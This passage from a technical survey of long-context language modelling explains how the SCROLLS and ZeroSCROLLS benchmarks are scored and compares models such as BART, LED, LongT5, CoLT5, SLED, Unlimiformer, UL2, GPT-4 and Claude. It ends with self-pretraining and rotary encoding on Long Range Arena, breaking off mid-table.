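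The test documents are public, but Shaham and colleagues kept the answers private. Researchers upload their model's outputs for all seven datasets to the SCROLLS website, which calculates the scores and publishes them on a leaderboard.

### How the scores work

Three of the datasets require summaries, which a program compares with the human-written reference using ROUGE. This is a family of measures of word overlap. ROUGE-1 counts single words that the two summaries share, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, not necessarily without gaps. SCROLLS combines the three with a geometric mean:

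score = (ROUGE-1 × ROUGE-2 × ROUGE-L)^(1/3)

For example, one of the first models scored 56.2, 26.6 and 28.8 on GovReport. The geometric mean of these scores, which is the cube root of their product, is 35.0, while their ordinary average is 37.2. A geometric mean responds equally to equal percentage changes in any of the scores, so ROUGE-2 carries as much weight as ROUGE-1 although its values are usually much lower.

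Qasper and NarrativeQA use an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One NarrativeQA question asks whose initials are on a burnt letter in *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, and the reference answer is "Laura Lyons". If a model answers "Mrs Laura Lyons", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8, or 80 on the SCROLLS scale. When a question has several reference answers, SCROLLS uses the one that gives the highest F1.

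QuALITY and ContractNLI use exact match, the percentage of outputs that match the correct answer, ignoring differences in capitalization, punctuation and very common words. The overall SCROLLS score is the unweighted average of the seven results.

Both ROUGE and F1 depend on shared wording, so a correct answer in different words can score poorly. Shaham and colleagues call this the benchmark's main limitation for summaries and leave open the possibility of replacing ROUGE later.

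### Scattered evidence

Shaham and colleagues illustrate how widely evidence can be scattered with a QuALITY question about a science-fiction story, in which a character named Korvin deals with aliens called the Tr'en. The question asks why an expert's frown is so horrible. According to the correct answer, it is because the Tr'en have fifty-eight pointed teeth. The three wrong answers interpret the frown as a sign that Korvin is lying or hiding something. The clues appear in this order:

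1. About 600 words into the story, a green being introduces himself as Didyak of the Tr'en.
2. Some 260 words later, Didyak smiles and reveals fifty-eight teeth, most of them pointed.
3. Nearly 1,400 words after that, one of the experts turns out to be a small emerald-green being.
4. A few lines later, the expert frowns and shows all his teeth.

A careful reader infers from the colour that the expert is one of the Tr'en and remembers their teeth. But the sentence about the frown also mentions teeth, and only one of the four options does, so a model that finds this sentence can pick the right answer without the other three clues.

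To measure how scattered the evidence is across whole datasets, Shaham and colleagues defined a quantity called spread. They take every pair of adjacent words in the correct output and find where it first occurs in the document, ignoring pairs that do not occur at all. The spread is the standard deviation of these positions. If m pairs first occur at positions p₁ to pₘ, with mean p̄, then

spread = √((1/m) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²)

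Suppose an answer has three word pairs, which first occur at positions 100, 900 and 2,000. The mean position is 1,000, and the pairs are 900, 100 and 1,000 words away from it. The squares of these distances add up to 1,820,000. Dividing by three and taking the square root gives a spread of about 779 words.

In SQuAD and Natural Questions, two popular question-answering datasets, the spread is typically under five words because the answer is usually a short phrase copied from the text. In the SCROLLS datasets with questions or statements, it is usually hundreds of words. In NarrativeQA, many answers have word pairs that are close together, but a sizeable group have pairs that are very far apart. The spread in the summarisation datasets is on average 1.5 to 2 times that of arXiv papers, and far larger than that of news articles.

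Unlike LRA's "required attention span", spread does not depend on a trained model. But it is only indirect evidence that a task requires distant text, because it measures where certain words occur, not which passages a reader needs.

Length alone can increase spread. If word pairs are scattered evenly over a document of n words, their spread is about 0.29n, or nearly 2,300 words for an average government report. These reports are about 1.5 times as long as the arXiv papers, which may explain much of the difference in spread between the two. Length does not explain the result for SummScreenFD, whose transcripts are much shorter than the reports. Spread also ignores repetition. For example, a fact may first appear in the introduction and again in the conclusion, next to everything else the answer requires.

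In ContractNLI, the word pairs that match a statement can be spread widely across a contract, even when judging the statement takes little of the text. Shaham and colleagues measured this spread by treating the statement as the output and finding where its word pairs first occurred in the contract. These places may be hundreds of words apart because legal phrases recur throughout a contract. But when Koreeda and Manning had annotators mark the evidence, most of the statements that a contract supported or contradicted needed only one or two passages, each a sentence or an item in a list.

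There is more direct evidence for QuALITY, because Pang and colleagues asked the unhurried readers how much of the text each question required. The readers chose "at least a third" or "most or all" of the text in 26.1 per cent of ratings for the hard questions and 21.7 per cent for the easy ones. In 81.3 per cent of ratings for the hard questions, they chose at least a long paragraph or two. The readers often disagreed with each other, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that most questions depend on a moderate amount of text. *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark that reuses 202 of the questions, likewise reports that extracting paragraphs is enough to solve most of them.

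Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, define a task's scope as the amount of information it requires and its dispersion as the difficulty of finding that information. A single measure of distance does not distinguish the two. Counting the syllables in a document has a large scope but low dispersion, because every word matters and none is hard to find. Goldman and colleagues rate the SCROLLS summarisation tasks as high in dispersion, since important facts are mixed in with unimportant ones. They place Qasper and NarrativeQA among the datasets with relatively accessible answers. They describe these placements as subjective, and the one for Qasper is debatable, since more than half of its text-based answers need several paragraphs.

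### The first models

Shaham and colleagues tested two pretrained models. One, BART, is a transformer with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. It learned to restore damaged text in sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, so for SCROLLS it received only the first 1,024 tokens of each input.

The other model was the Longformer Encoder-Decoder (LED), which Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020) derived from BART in *Longformer*. Its encoder uses Longformer's sliding window and global tokens and can process 16,384 tokens. LED starts with BART's weights, but BART has only 1,024 position vectors, so LED starts with sixteen copies of them in a row. It had no pretraining on long texts.

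The two models could process very different amounts of text. The smaller limit, 1,024 tokens, is roughly 800 words at about 1.2 tokens per word, the ratio in QuALITY. That is about half of an average contract, a tenth of a government report and less than 2 per cent of a NarrativeQA story. LED's limit of 16,384 tokens is enough for the average document in six of the datasets and for about a quarter of a NarrativeQA story.

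Shaham and colleagues fine-tuned both models on each dataset separately, trying six learning rates for each combination. They also calculated a naive baseline that requires no model. For most tasks, it copies the beginning of the input, up to the usual output length. For QuALITY it always picks the most common option, and for ContractNLI the most common label for each of the 17 statements. The table's figures for the first three datasets are geometric means of the ROUGE scores.

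| Dataset | Naive | BART, 1,024 tokens | LED, 1,024 tokens | LED, 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | 25.6 | 27.2 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| SummScreenFD | 7.3 | 13.1 | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| QMSum | 6.4 | 17.6 | 14.5 | 14.7 |
| Qasper | 3.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 | 26.6 |
| NarrativeQA | 1.5 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| QuALITY | 25.2 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 25.8 |
| ContractNLI | 66.0 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 71.5 |
| Average | 19.35 | 29.01 | 27.06 | 29.16 |

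The average needs some care to interpret because scores on the seven datasets are not on the same scale. ContractNLI alone contributes 9.4 of the naive baseline's 19.35 points, even though that baseline never uses the contract. Neither model did noticeably better than guessing on QuALITY, so results on that dataset could not yet distinguish between them.

Human results suggest that the models had plenty of room for improvement. On QuALITY, the majority vote of three new readers was correct 93.5 per cent of the time. On NarrativeQA, Shaham and colleagues compared the two reference answers to each question and found an F1 of 58.7, against 18.5 for the better model. On Qasper, different people's answers had an F1 of 60.9, against 26.6 for LED. Two correct answers often use different words, so an F1 of about 60 does not mean that people were wrong 40 per cent of the time. Dasigi and colleagues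 call the Qasper figure a lower bound, partly because they compared each person's answer with fewer references than a model's answer gets. The summarisation datasets have no comparable figure.

### Why BART and LED nearly tied

LED processed up to sixteen times as much text as BART but scored only 0.15 points higher on average. The averages are close because larger differences on individual datasets cancel out, so the results do not support the explanation that the additional text was of little use. LED was 7.8 points ahead on GovReport and 3.1 on NarrativeQA, but 5.9 points behind on ContractNLI, 2.9 on QMSum and 1.2 on SummScreenFD.

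Shaham and colleagues suspected that LED had not fully adapted to sliding-window attention. LED started from weights that BART had learned with full attention on short inputs, and it may need many examples to adjust them to a sliding window and long documents. It did best on GovReport and NarrativeQA, the two largest datasets.

The comparison at equal length supports this explanation. At 1,024 tokens, both models read the same text and had started with the same weights, and LED's 1,024-token window covered most of the input. LED still scored almost two points less than BART, so something about the conversion or the training evidently lowered its accuracy. Increasing LED's limit from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens raised its average by 2.1 points, which made up for the loss.

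Most of that gain, however, comes from GovReport, where LED's score rose by 10.3 points. The average over the other six datasets rose by only about 0.7. On QuALITY and ContractNLI, longer inputs slightly lowered the score. The number of training examples does not fully explain the results either, since LED was furthest behind BART on ContractNLI, the third-largest dataset.

A shortage of training data seems to explain much of the result on QuALITY, which has only 2,523 training questions. Pang and colleagues also tested LED on QuALITY, where it scored 25.1 per cent, about the same as guessing. Training it on RACE first, a set of about 88,000 exam questions on passages of some 320 words, raised its score to 37.2 per cent. Such short passages could hardly have taught the model to use distant text, so the low score had more to do with difficulty answering multiple-choice questions than with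 length. Pang and colleagues' best model given only the questions and options scored 43.3 per cent. Their best model overall scored 55.4 per cent using about 300 words of sentences extracted from the text.

Shaham and colleagues' setup may also have lowered LED's scores. For question answering, Beltagy and colleagues had given every question token global attention, so that each part of the document could attend directly to the question. Shaham and colleagues instead used the summarisation setting, in which only the first token has global attention, for all tasks. Parts of the document far from the question therefore had little access to it in the encoder.

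Ivgi, Shaham and Berant (2022), in *Efficient Long-Text Understanding with Short-Text Models*, retrained both models and gave all question tokens global attention in LED. BART's average rose to 30.6 and LED's to 33.6, widening the gap from 0.15 points to 3.0. LED's accuracy on ContractNLI rose from 71.5 to 82.9 per cent, well above BART's 77.1. Ivgi and colleagues attribute LED's improvement to the global question tokens, but this can't be the only reason, because LED also improved considerably on SummScreenFD, which has no questions, and BART gained 1.6 points without any change to its attention. They had also used a narrower window for LED and retuned the training settings.

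The original near-tie was therefore weak evidence about the value of long inputs. It showed that a model could accept an entire document and still gain little from it, which was a warning against judging models by their maximum input length. But BART and LED differed in their attention as well as in the amount of text they processed. Ivgi and colleagues ran a better test by varying only the amount of text given to their own model, which also builds on BART. Its scores rose more or less steadily with input length on every dataset except QuALITY.

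## From specialised long-text models to general language models on SCROLLS

The best average score on SCROLLS rose from about 29 in January 2022 to 43.5 in March 2023. Some researchers pretrained new models for long text, some adapted existing models pretrained on short text, and some changed what a model learns to predict during pretraining. All of these models still needed fine-tuning on each dataset. By 2023, general language models could attempt the same tasks from an instruction alone.

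### Models pretrained for long text

*LongT5* (Guo, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) adapts T5, a Google encoder-decoder transformer that treats every task as turning one text into another, to long inputs. It replaces the full attention in T5's encoder with a pattern that needs less computation. Each token attends to the 127 tokens on either side of it. To cover distant text, every layer also divides the input into blocks of 16 tokens, adds up the vectors in each block and normalises the sum to get one summary vector per block. Every token attends to all of these summaries.

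An input of 16,384 tokens has 1,024 blocks, so a token needs at most 255 + 1,024 = 1,279 scores instead of 16,384. The number of scores for distant text still grows with the square of the length, but it is one sixteenth of what full attention needs. Longformer's users have to choose which tokens are global, but LongT5's users don't, because the model computes new summaries in every layer.

Guo and colleagues also changed the pretraining task. T5 had learned to fill short gaps in a text. For LongT5, they removed the sentences that shared the most wording with the rest of the document and trained the model to write them out, which resembles writing a summary. Compared with T5's gap-filling, this raised ROUGE-1 on scientific papers from 43.5 to 45.0 and F1 on Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, from 63.1 to 66.9.

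LongT5 made attention cheap enough that most of the remaining computation was in the feed-forward and projection layers, which process every token. Ainslie, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *CoLT5*, reasoned that many tokens in a long document, such as filler words and irrelevant passages, do not need all of it. Each CoLT5 layer therefore has a light branch for all tokens and a heavy branch for a selected few. The layer scores token i by multiplying its vector Xᵢ with a learned vector u:

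sᵢ = Xᵢ · u

The highest-scoring tokens go through the heavy branch as well. The layer scales the heavy branch's output by a normalised version of the score, so training can adjust u.

For a 16,384-token input, every token goes through a feed-forward network of half the usual width, and 1,024 of them also go through one four times the usual width. In attention, every token attends to its neighbours, and 1,024 selected queries also attend to 2,048 selected keys. This adds about 2.1 million scores per head, compared with 268 million for full attention. The layer selects queries and keys separately because the tokens that benefit from distant information are not necessarily the ones that contain it.

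CoLT5's accuracy depends partly on learning which tokens to send through the heavy branch. When Ainslie and colleagues sent evenly spaced tokens instead, the average score over nine long-text tasks fell from 42.5 to 40.5. Compared with LongT5, CoLT5 improved speed more than accuracy. On the seven SCROLLS datasets, the largest CoLT5 (XL) averaged 43.5 and the largest LongT5 averaged 42.5. The middle-sized versions tied at about 41, and the smallest CoLT5 was a point behind the smallest LongT5. At the largest size, CoLT5 processed 2.3 inputs per second on one chip, while LongT5 processed 1.2 even with the same faster decoder.

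### Short-text models adapted to long text

Pretraining a model for long text is expensive, and Ivgi and colleagues wanted to reuse existing models. Their method, SLED, assumes that an encoder needs only nearby text to represent a token well and that the decoder can connect distant passages. It works in four steps:

1. SLED divides the document into overlapping chunks of 256 tokens.
2. It puts the question, if there is one, in front of every chunk and runs the encoder of BART or T5 on each chunk separately.
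3. It keeps the vectors of the middle 128 tokens of each chunk. The 64 tokens on either side serve only as context.
4. It joins the remaining vectors into one sequence, and the decoder attends to all of them while it writes the answer.

A document of 16,384 tokens gives about 128 chunks. Excluding the question, the encoder computes roughly 8.4 million attention scores per head and layer, 1/32 of the number full attention would need.

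Ivgi and colleagues checked the assumption with two experiments. In one, they hid the paragraph that answers a question among nine irrelevant ones. SLED's F1 was 87.6, almost the same as the 88.1 of an ordinary BART given only the right paragraph. In the other, each question required facts from two paragraphs, which SLED encoded in separate chunks. It scored 76.5, against 78.6 for a BART with full attention over both. Accuracy fell considerably when the chunks did not include the question. Ivgi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the method. If a chapter refers to "the room" and an earlier chapter explains which room, the encoder has no access to the explanation.

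SLED's decoder attends to every token, which limits it to about 16,000 tokens on a single GPU. *Unlimiformer* (Bertsch, Alon and colleagues, 2023) replaced this step with a search. Like SLED, it encodes the document in overlapping chunks, but it stores the resulting vectors in an index. Each time the decoder attends to the document, each head retrieves only the highest-scoring vectors, as many as the original model could process (1,024 for BART). In preliminary tests, these vectors received more than 99 per cent of the attention.

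The obvious way to build such an index is costly because each head in each layer computes its own keys and values. A decoder with 6 layers of 12 heads would need 2 × 6 × 12 = 144 indexes. Bertsch and colleagues avoided this by regrouping the multiplication. If h is a vector in the decoder, E contains the encoder's vectors, and W_Q and W_K are a head's learned matrices for queries and keys, then

QKᵀ = (hW_Q)(EW_K)ᵀ = (hW_QW_Kᵀ)Eᵀ

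The part in brackets on the right differs between heads, but E does not, so one index of E serves every head and layer. At 1,024 two-byte numbers per token, a million tokens take about 2 gigabytes.

Unlimiformer can improve a model without retraining it. Adding it to an already trained BART raised ROUGE-1 on GovReport from 48.7 to 49.7, while adding SLED in the same way lowered it to 45.8. When Bertsch and colleagues also used Unlimiformer in training, their small BART reached 56.6, against 54.7 with SLED. SLED did better on question answering. On the Qasper validation set, Unlimiformer raised the small BART's F1 from 22.0 to 27.5, while in Ivgi and colleagues' experiments SLED raised it from 23.3 to 35.8. One possible reason is that SLED puts the question next to every part of the document.

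Bertsch and colleagues also tried summarising whole novels, averaging about 143,000 tokens, and the result casts doubt on ROUGE. A BART that received only the first 1,024 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the average novel, scored 36.4 on ROUGE-1, against 36.8 for a version with access to the entire book. But the version with the whole book mentioned twice as many of the people, places and other named things in the reference summary, 20.3 per cent against 10.0.

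In *Investigating Efficiently Extending Transformers for Long Input Summarization*, Phang, Zhao and Liu (2022) built PEGASUS-X from PEGASUS, a summarisation model pretrained on short inputs. They gave it local attention within separate blocks and 128 global tokens, and shifted the block boundaries by half a block in every other layer so that information could cross them. They then pretrained the model for another 300,000 steps on inputs of 4,096 tokens.

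Before settling on this design, they compared several encoders in otherwise identical models, each of which kept the same kind of attention from pretraining through fine-tuning. On GovReport, the geometric mean of the ROUGE scores was 37.1 for plain local attention, 37.3 for BigBird and 38.0 for local attention with global tokens. The Performer scored only 30.3. Xiong and colleagues had already found the same weakness in encoder-only models. The Performer's respectable LRA score was therefore a poor predictor of its performance in summarisation models too.

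PEGASUS-X scored 38.5 on GovReport, a record at the time, although it had 568 million parameters and the largest LongT5 had about 3 billion. LongT5's score of 36.0 was probably too low. Ainslie and colleagues later reported 40.5 for the same version of LongT5, with its other six SCROLLS scores unchanged. Guo and colleagues had normally limited LongT5's summaries to 512 tokens, while Ainslie and colleagues allowed 1,024 for GovReport, as Phang and colleagues had for PEGASUS-X. GovReport's reference summaries average about 600 tokens, so the lower limit would have cut many summaries short. PEGASUS-X's lead may therefore have come from the higher output limit rather than the model. On the other two summarisation datasets, PEGASUS-X was behind the largest LongT5, by 0.6 points on SummScreenFD and 2.3 on QMSum.

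### A new pretraining objective

Tay and Dehghani, who had also led LRA, and their colleagues (2022) designed UL2 as a single model that would work well on any language task, with no special mechanism for long inputs. They argued that the pretraining objective matters more than the choice between an encoder-decoder and a decoder alone, and they combined seven training tasks in roughly equal proportion. In some, the model fills short gaps that make up 15 per cent of the text, as T5 does. In one, it continues a text whose last quarter is missing. The rest are harder gap-filling tasks, in which half the text is missing or the gaps average 64 tokens. A marker at the start of the input indicates the kind of task.

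The largest UL2 model trained by Tay and colleagues had about 20 billion parameters and saw a trillion tokens in training. With inputs of only about 2,000 tokens, it averaged 37.9 on SCROLLS, compared with an earlier best of 29.2. Tay and colleagues didn't try longer inputs because this was already a record. While preparing to publish, they learned of LongT5's results with 16,000 tokens, and they expected longer inputs to raise UL2's score significantly.

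This result does not show how much the new objective contributed, because UL2 was also far larger than the earlier models. Ainslie and colleagues later ran a fairer test with CoLT5, pretraining the smallest version once with a variant of UL2's mixture and once with LongT5's objective of writing missing sentences. After fine-tuning, the two averaged 37.9 and 38.2 on the SCROLLS validation sets, so the mixture gave no advantage. However, it did give CoLT5 a useful ability to learn a task from a few examples in its input. Models pretrained to write missing sentences scored almost zero at this in early tests.

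### How much came from length, size and pretraining

The next table compares models that differ in size and in how much text they could process. The summaries column shows the mean score across the three summarisation datasets. Ivgi and colleagues collected most of the scores in 2022. The last row comes from Ainslie and colleagues and benefits from the higher output limit on GovReport.

| Model | Parameters | Input tokens | Summaries | Qasper | NarrativeQA | QuALITY | ContractNLI | Average |
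|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 406 million | 1,024 | 21.0 | 29.2 | 18.3 | 34.8 | 79.7 | 32.1 |
| BART-large with SLED | 406 million | 16,384 | 24.3 | 46.9 | 24.1 | 34.8 | 87.3 | 38.0 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 2,048 | 23.0 | 37.6 | 24.2 | 45.8 | 88.7 | 37.9 |
| LongT5 base | 220 million | 16,384 | 24.9 | 46.6 | 23.0 | 37.9 | 85.6 | 38.2 |
| LongT5 large | 770 million | 16,384 | 25.3 | 52.3 | 27.2 | 40.6 | 87.3 | 40.5 |
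| LongT5 XL | 3 billion | 16,384 | 25.5 | 53.1 | 29.3 | 46.0 | 88.2 | 41.9 |
| CoLT5 XL | Over 3 billion | 16,384 | 27.7 | 53.9 | 31.1 | 48.1 | 88.4 | 43.5 |

The first two rows give the clearest estimate of how much longer input helps, because both models start from the same weights. SLED raised the average score by 5.9 points for BART-large, 4.8 for the smaller BART and 7.0 for T5. Most of these gains probably come from the longer input, although SLED also narrows the encoder's attention and repeats the question. Qasper alone accounts for over 40 per cent of BART-large's gain, while its QuALITY score did not improve.

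Model size had a different effect, helping question answering more than summarisation. The largest LongT5 had about fourteen times as many parameters as the smallest, and its average score was 3.7 points higher. It scored 8.1 points higher on QuALITY, 6.5 on Qasper and 6.3 on NarrativeQA, but only 0.7 higher on summarisation. UL2 and BART-large with SLED had almost the same average, which hides large differences on individual tasks. UL2 was about 50 times as large and received an eighth as much text. It scored 11 points higher on QuALITY, where size helps, and 9 points lower on Qasper, where the answer is often deep in the paper.

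The effect of long-text pretraining is harder to isolate. The small T5 with SLED scored 33.3 and the LongT5 of the same size scored 38.2, but the two differ in both pretraining and attention. Phang and colleagues separated these factors on scientific papers from arXiv. The new attention pattern for long inputs raised the score of their smaller PEGASUS from 29.2 to 34.4, and additional pretraining on long inputs then raised it to 36.1.

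Even this smaller gain may come partly from training for longer. When Phang and colleagues held the total number of pretraining tokens constant, a model pretrained on long inputs for half of those tokens scored 38.7 on GovReport, barely above the 38.4 of a model pretrained only on short inputs. A model pretrained only on long inputs scored 37.9. To handle long documents, these models therefore mostly needed language skills, which they could learn from short passages, and access to the text during fine-tuning.

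### ZeroSCROLLS

By 2023, companies were selling language models that could follow written instructions, and few users would fine-tune a separate copy for each task. *ZeroSCROLLS*, from the same group as SCROLLS, appeared in May of that year. It tests zero-shot use, in which a model receives an instruction but no training examples for the task. The benchmark has test sets of at most 500 examples per task, small validation sets and no training data.

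ZeroSCROLLS has ten tasks and takes six of them from SCROLLS, leaving out only ContractNLI. Two of the four new tasks adapt existing datasets. SQuALITY asks for a summary of a story that answers a guiding question. MuSiQue provides 20 Wikipedia paragraphs and a question that requires facts from several of them. A fifth of the MuSiQue questions can't be answered from the paragraphs, and the model should reply that they are unanswerable.

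Shaham and colleagues designed the other two, SpaceDigest and BookSumSort, so that a model has to combine information from the whole input. In SpaceDigest, the model receives 50 reviews of a hotel without their star ratings and has to estimate what percentage are positive. The task excludes three-star reviews because they could count as either positive or negative. People can easily judge individual reviews, and five annotators made only eight mistakes in 500.

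If p is the correct share and p̂ the model's estimate, both as fractions, the score is:

score = 2^(−10 × |p − p̂|)

The score halves with every 10 percentage points of error. If 60 per cent of the reviews are positive and the model answers 70, it scores 2⁻¹, or 50 per cent. If it answers 80, it scores 2⁻², or 25 per cent. Misjudging one review out of 50 shifts the estimate by 2 points and reduces the score to 87 per cent. An answer without a percentage scores zero.

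In BookSumSort, a model gets summaries of a book's chapters in random order and has to list them in the original order. Shaham and colleagues chose 125 books and shuffled each book's summaries in four ways. They edited the summaries by hand to remove clues such as chapter numbers. The score is the percentage of pairs of summaries in the correct order. With four chapters there are six pairs, so the answer 2, 1, 4, 3 gets two pairs wrong and scores 67 per cent. A random order scores 50 per cent on average, but an answer that leaves out or repeats a chapter scores zero.

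### The results in 2023

Shaham and colleagues tested seven general models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Flan-UL2, a version of UL2 trained further to follow instructions. They added the fine-tuned CoLT5 XL for comparison where possible. Their naive baseline copies random passages from the document, guesses, or always gives the same answer.

| Task | GPT-4 | Claude | Flan-UL2 | CoLT5, fine-tuned | People | Naive |
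|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | 26.3 | 24.2 | 16.1 | 41.0 | – | 22.6 |
| SummScreenFD | 17.3 | 16.1 | 11.5 | 20.0 | – | 6.7 |
| QMSum | 18.5 | 14.6 | 13.6 | 22.5 | – | 6.7 |
| SQuALITY | 22.6 | 21.0 | 5.7 | – | 23.6 | 10.5 |
| Qasper | 50.7 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 53.1 | 67.7 | 6.1 |
| NarrativeQA | 27.6 | 32.6 | 25.5 | 31.0 | 58.2 | 2.1 |
| QuALITY | 89.2 | 84.8 | 75.6 | 47.0 | 93.5 | 26.6 |
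| MuSiQue | 41.1 | 36.1 | 51.3 | – | 74.8 | 20.0 |
| SpaceDigest | 62.8 | 61.6 | 36.0 | – | 93.3 | 45.0 |
| BookSumSort | 60.5 | 47.4 | 14.0 | – | – | 50.0 |
| Average | 41.7 | 39.1 | 30.6 | – | – | 19.6 |

The biggest change was on QuALITY. GPT-4 scored 89.2 per cent without any training on the task, while CoLT5 had reached only 47.0 with fine-tuning and twice the input length. Experiments with Flan-T5, an instruction-following version of T5, indicate that much of QuALITY's difficulty lay in reasoning and general knowledge. With inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, Flan-T5's accuracy rose from 34.6 per cent at 60 million parameters to 75.2 at 11 billion. When Shaham and colleagues limited the largest version to 512 tokens, it still scored 48.2, more than CoLT5 with 16,384.

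Longer inputs also helped, but only for models that could use them. The largest Flan-T5 gained 27 points on QuALITY when its input grew from 512 to 8,192 tokens, whereas BART had gained nothing from the longer inputs that SLED allowed. The flat result in 2022 was therefore due to the models' weakness and did not show that the rest of the story was irrelevant.

On BookSumSort, only GPT-4 beat the naive score. Claude's 47.4 is close to what random ordering would give. Flan-UL2's 14.0 is too low for random ordering, so most of its answers were probably not valid lists.

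SpaceDigest depends less on the complete input than its design suggests. When Shaham and colleagues cut Claude's window from 8,000 to 4,096 tokens, Claude's score on the task fell only from 61.6 to 61.1. The smaller window holds about 30 of the 50 reviews, enough to estimate the percentage of positive reviews to within roughly 6 points. The order of chapters can't be estimated from a sample in this way, and Claude's score on that task fell from 47.4 to 37.6.

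### Answers in the wrong form

GPT-4 scored lower than CoLT5 on all three summarisation datasets where both were tested, by almost 15 points on GovReport. This is partly because fine-tuning teaches a model the length and style of the reference summaries, while a zero-shot model has to infer them from the instruction. All the general models wrote GovReport summaries that were too short, which lowers ROUGE because a short text can match only a few of the reference's words. A random 500-word passage from the report scored 22.6, while ChatGPT's summaries scored 21.3. No reader would prefer the random passage, so these scores are weak evidence of which summaries were useful.

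Format also affected scores on question answering. The instructions for NarrativeQA ask for a single phrase if possible. In a sample of 200 answers from each model, Claude followed this instruction 191 times and GPT-4 71 times, usually because GPT-4 wrote complete sentences. F1 penalises the extra words, so a correct two-word answer inside an eight-word sentence scores 0.4.

To see how much this mattered, Shaham and colleagues judged 100 answers per dataset by hand, ignoring their form. By this measure, GPT-4 was more accurate than Claude on NarrativeQA and than Flan-UL2 on Qasper, which reverses both rankings in the table. On MuSiQue, Flan-UL2's lead shrank. F1 cannot distinguish a wordy answer from a partly wrong one, though a model that ignores an explicit instruction does deserve some penalty.

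### Books in an 8,000-token window

GPT-4 could process 8,192 tokens at a time and Claude about 8,000, including the answer. At about 1.2 tokens per word, that is less than 7,000 words. The books and film scripts in NarrativeQA average about 49,000 words, so the models received roughly the first seventh of a typical story. Shaham and colleagues cut off the rest and added a note telling the model that text was missing.

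A question about the ending was then unanswerable unless the opening revealed the answer or the model knew the book from its training. GPT-4 replied that the available text did not contain the answer in 30 of the 200 sampled answers, while Claude did so only five times. Such a reply earns no credit even if it is correct, but a lucky guess does. Doubling Claude's window from 4,096 tokens raised its NarrativeQA score only from 31.7 to 32.6, because most of the book was still missing. The same change added 8 points on QuALITY, where the larger window holds most or all of a typical text.

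The NarrativeQA scores of 2023 therefore can't show how well these models understood whole books. Ainslie and colleagues had already found that the missing text was useful. CoLT5's score on this dataset kept rising as they increased its input to 64,000 tokens, slightly more than the median length of a story. None of the general models in the ZeroSCROLLS comparison could process that much.

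## How transformers caught up on Long Range Arena through changes in training

By 2023, pretrained transformers were summarising government reports and answering questions about long stories, yet the transformer's published LRA average was still 53.66, against 86.09 for S4. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) suspected that LRA's training conditions caused this discrepancy. When they added a pretraining phase that used no outside data, a transformer with no state space layers matched S4. *ICLR 2024 Outstanding Paper Awards* (Choi, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) lists their work among the five best papers at a leading machine-learning conference.

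### Self-pretraining

In self-pretraining, a model first learns from the inputs of the task's own training set, without the labels. Amos and colleagues' main version has four steps:

1. Set the labels aside and keep only the training inputs.
2. Hide a random share of each input: 50 per cent of the pixels in the image tasks, 15 per cent of the characters in Text and Retrieval, and 10 per cent of the symbols in ListOps.
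3. Train the model to fill in the hidden elements from the visible ones.
4. Give the model a new output layer that chooses a label, and fine-tune it on the labelled examples.

They also tried a causal version, in which the model reads from left to right and predicts each next element.

Amos and colleagues first kept LRA's prescribed model sizes. The transformer's average rose from 53.66 to 81.34 with hidden-element prediction and to 81.81 with next-element prediction. On Path-X, where every transformer of 2020 had scored at chance, the two versions reached 87.73 and 88.05 per cent. ListOps rose from 36.37 to 59.75, which is surprising because the digits in its expressions are random. A model can rarely work out a hidden digit from the others, so it must have learned something else useful for the task.

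Part of the 28-point gain comes from a weak baseline, because the 2020 models had trained only briefly on some tasks. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on every task except Path-X and trained their own transformers from scratch. Those transformers averaged 60.0 per cent, and self-pretraining raised the average to 78.0. The gain over the 2020 scores on the same five tasks had been about 26 points. A fair estimate of the gain from self-pretraining at the original model sizes is therefore closer to 18 points.

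### Rotary encoding and a larger model

To compare transformers with S4 at its best, Amos and colleagues enlarged most of the models and replaced the positional encoding with rotary encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues had introduced in 2021. Earlier encodings add a position vector to each element's vector, while rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys. It splits each query or key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by m times a fixed angle θ, where m is the element's position in the sequence.

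The rotations leave the lengths of the vectors unchanged, but they affect the score between a query at position m and a key at position n. If the complex numbers q and k stand for one pair from each vector before rotation, the pair contributes

Re[q k* e^(i(m−n)θ)]

to the score, where k* is the complex conjugate of k and Re takes the real part. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) gives this derivation. The positions enter only through their difference, m − n. With θ = 0.1 radians, positions 5 and 3 differ by an angle of 0.2, and so do positions 805 and 803.

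This helps with flattened pictures, where vertical neighbours are always the same number of positions apart and so always have the same relative angle between them. A model that learns to compare a pixel with the one below it can do so across the whole picture. If it learned a separate vector for each position, it would have to work out the layout from many individual positions.

Each pair has its own angle. Pairs that turn quickly distinguish neighbouring positions, while slower ones capture larger distances. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates these different scales. Rotary encoding also tends to favour nearby positions, though training can override this. If a query and a key are similar, their pairs line up at distance zero and become less aligned as the distance grows, which usually lowers the total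 score.

| Task | Transformer, 2020 | Original size, self-pretrained | Rotary, from scratch | Rotary, self-pretrained | S4, from scratch | S4, self-pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36.37 | 59.75 | 47.90 | 61.49 | 59.60 | 61.25 |
| Text | 64.27 | 89.27 | 79.08 | 91.02 | 86.82 | 90.34 |
| Retrieval | 57.46 | 88.64 | 82.31 | 91.57 | 90.90 | 88.74 |
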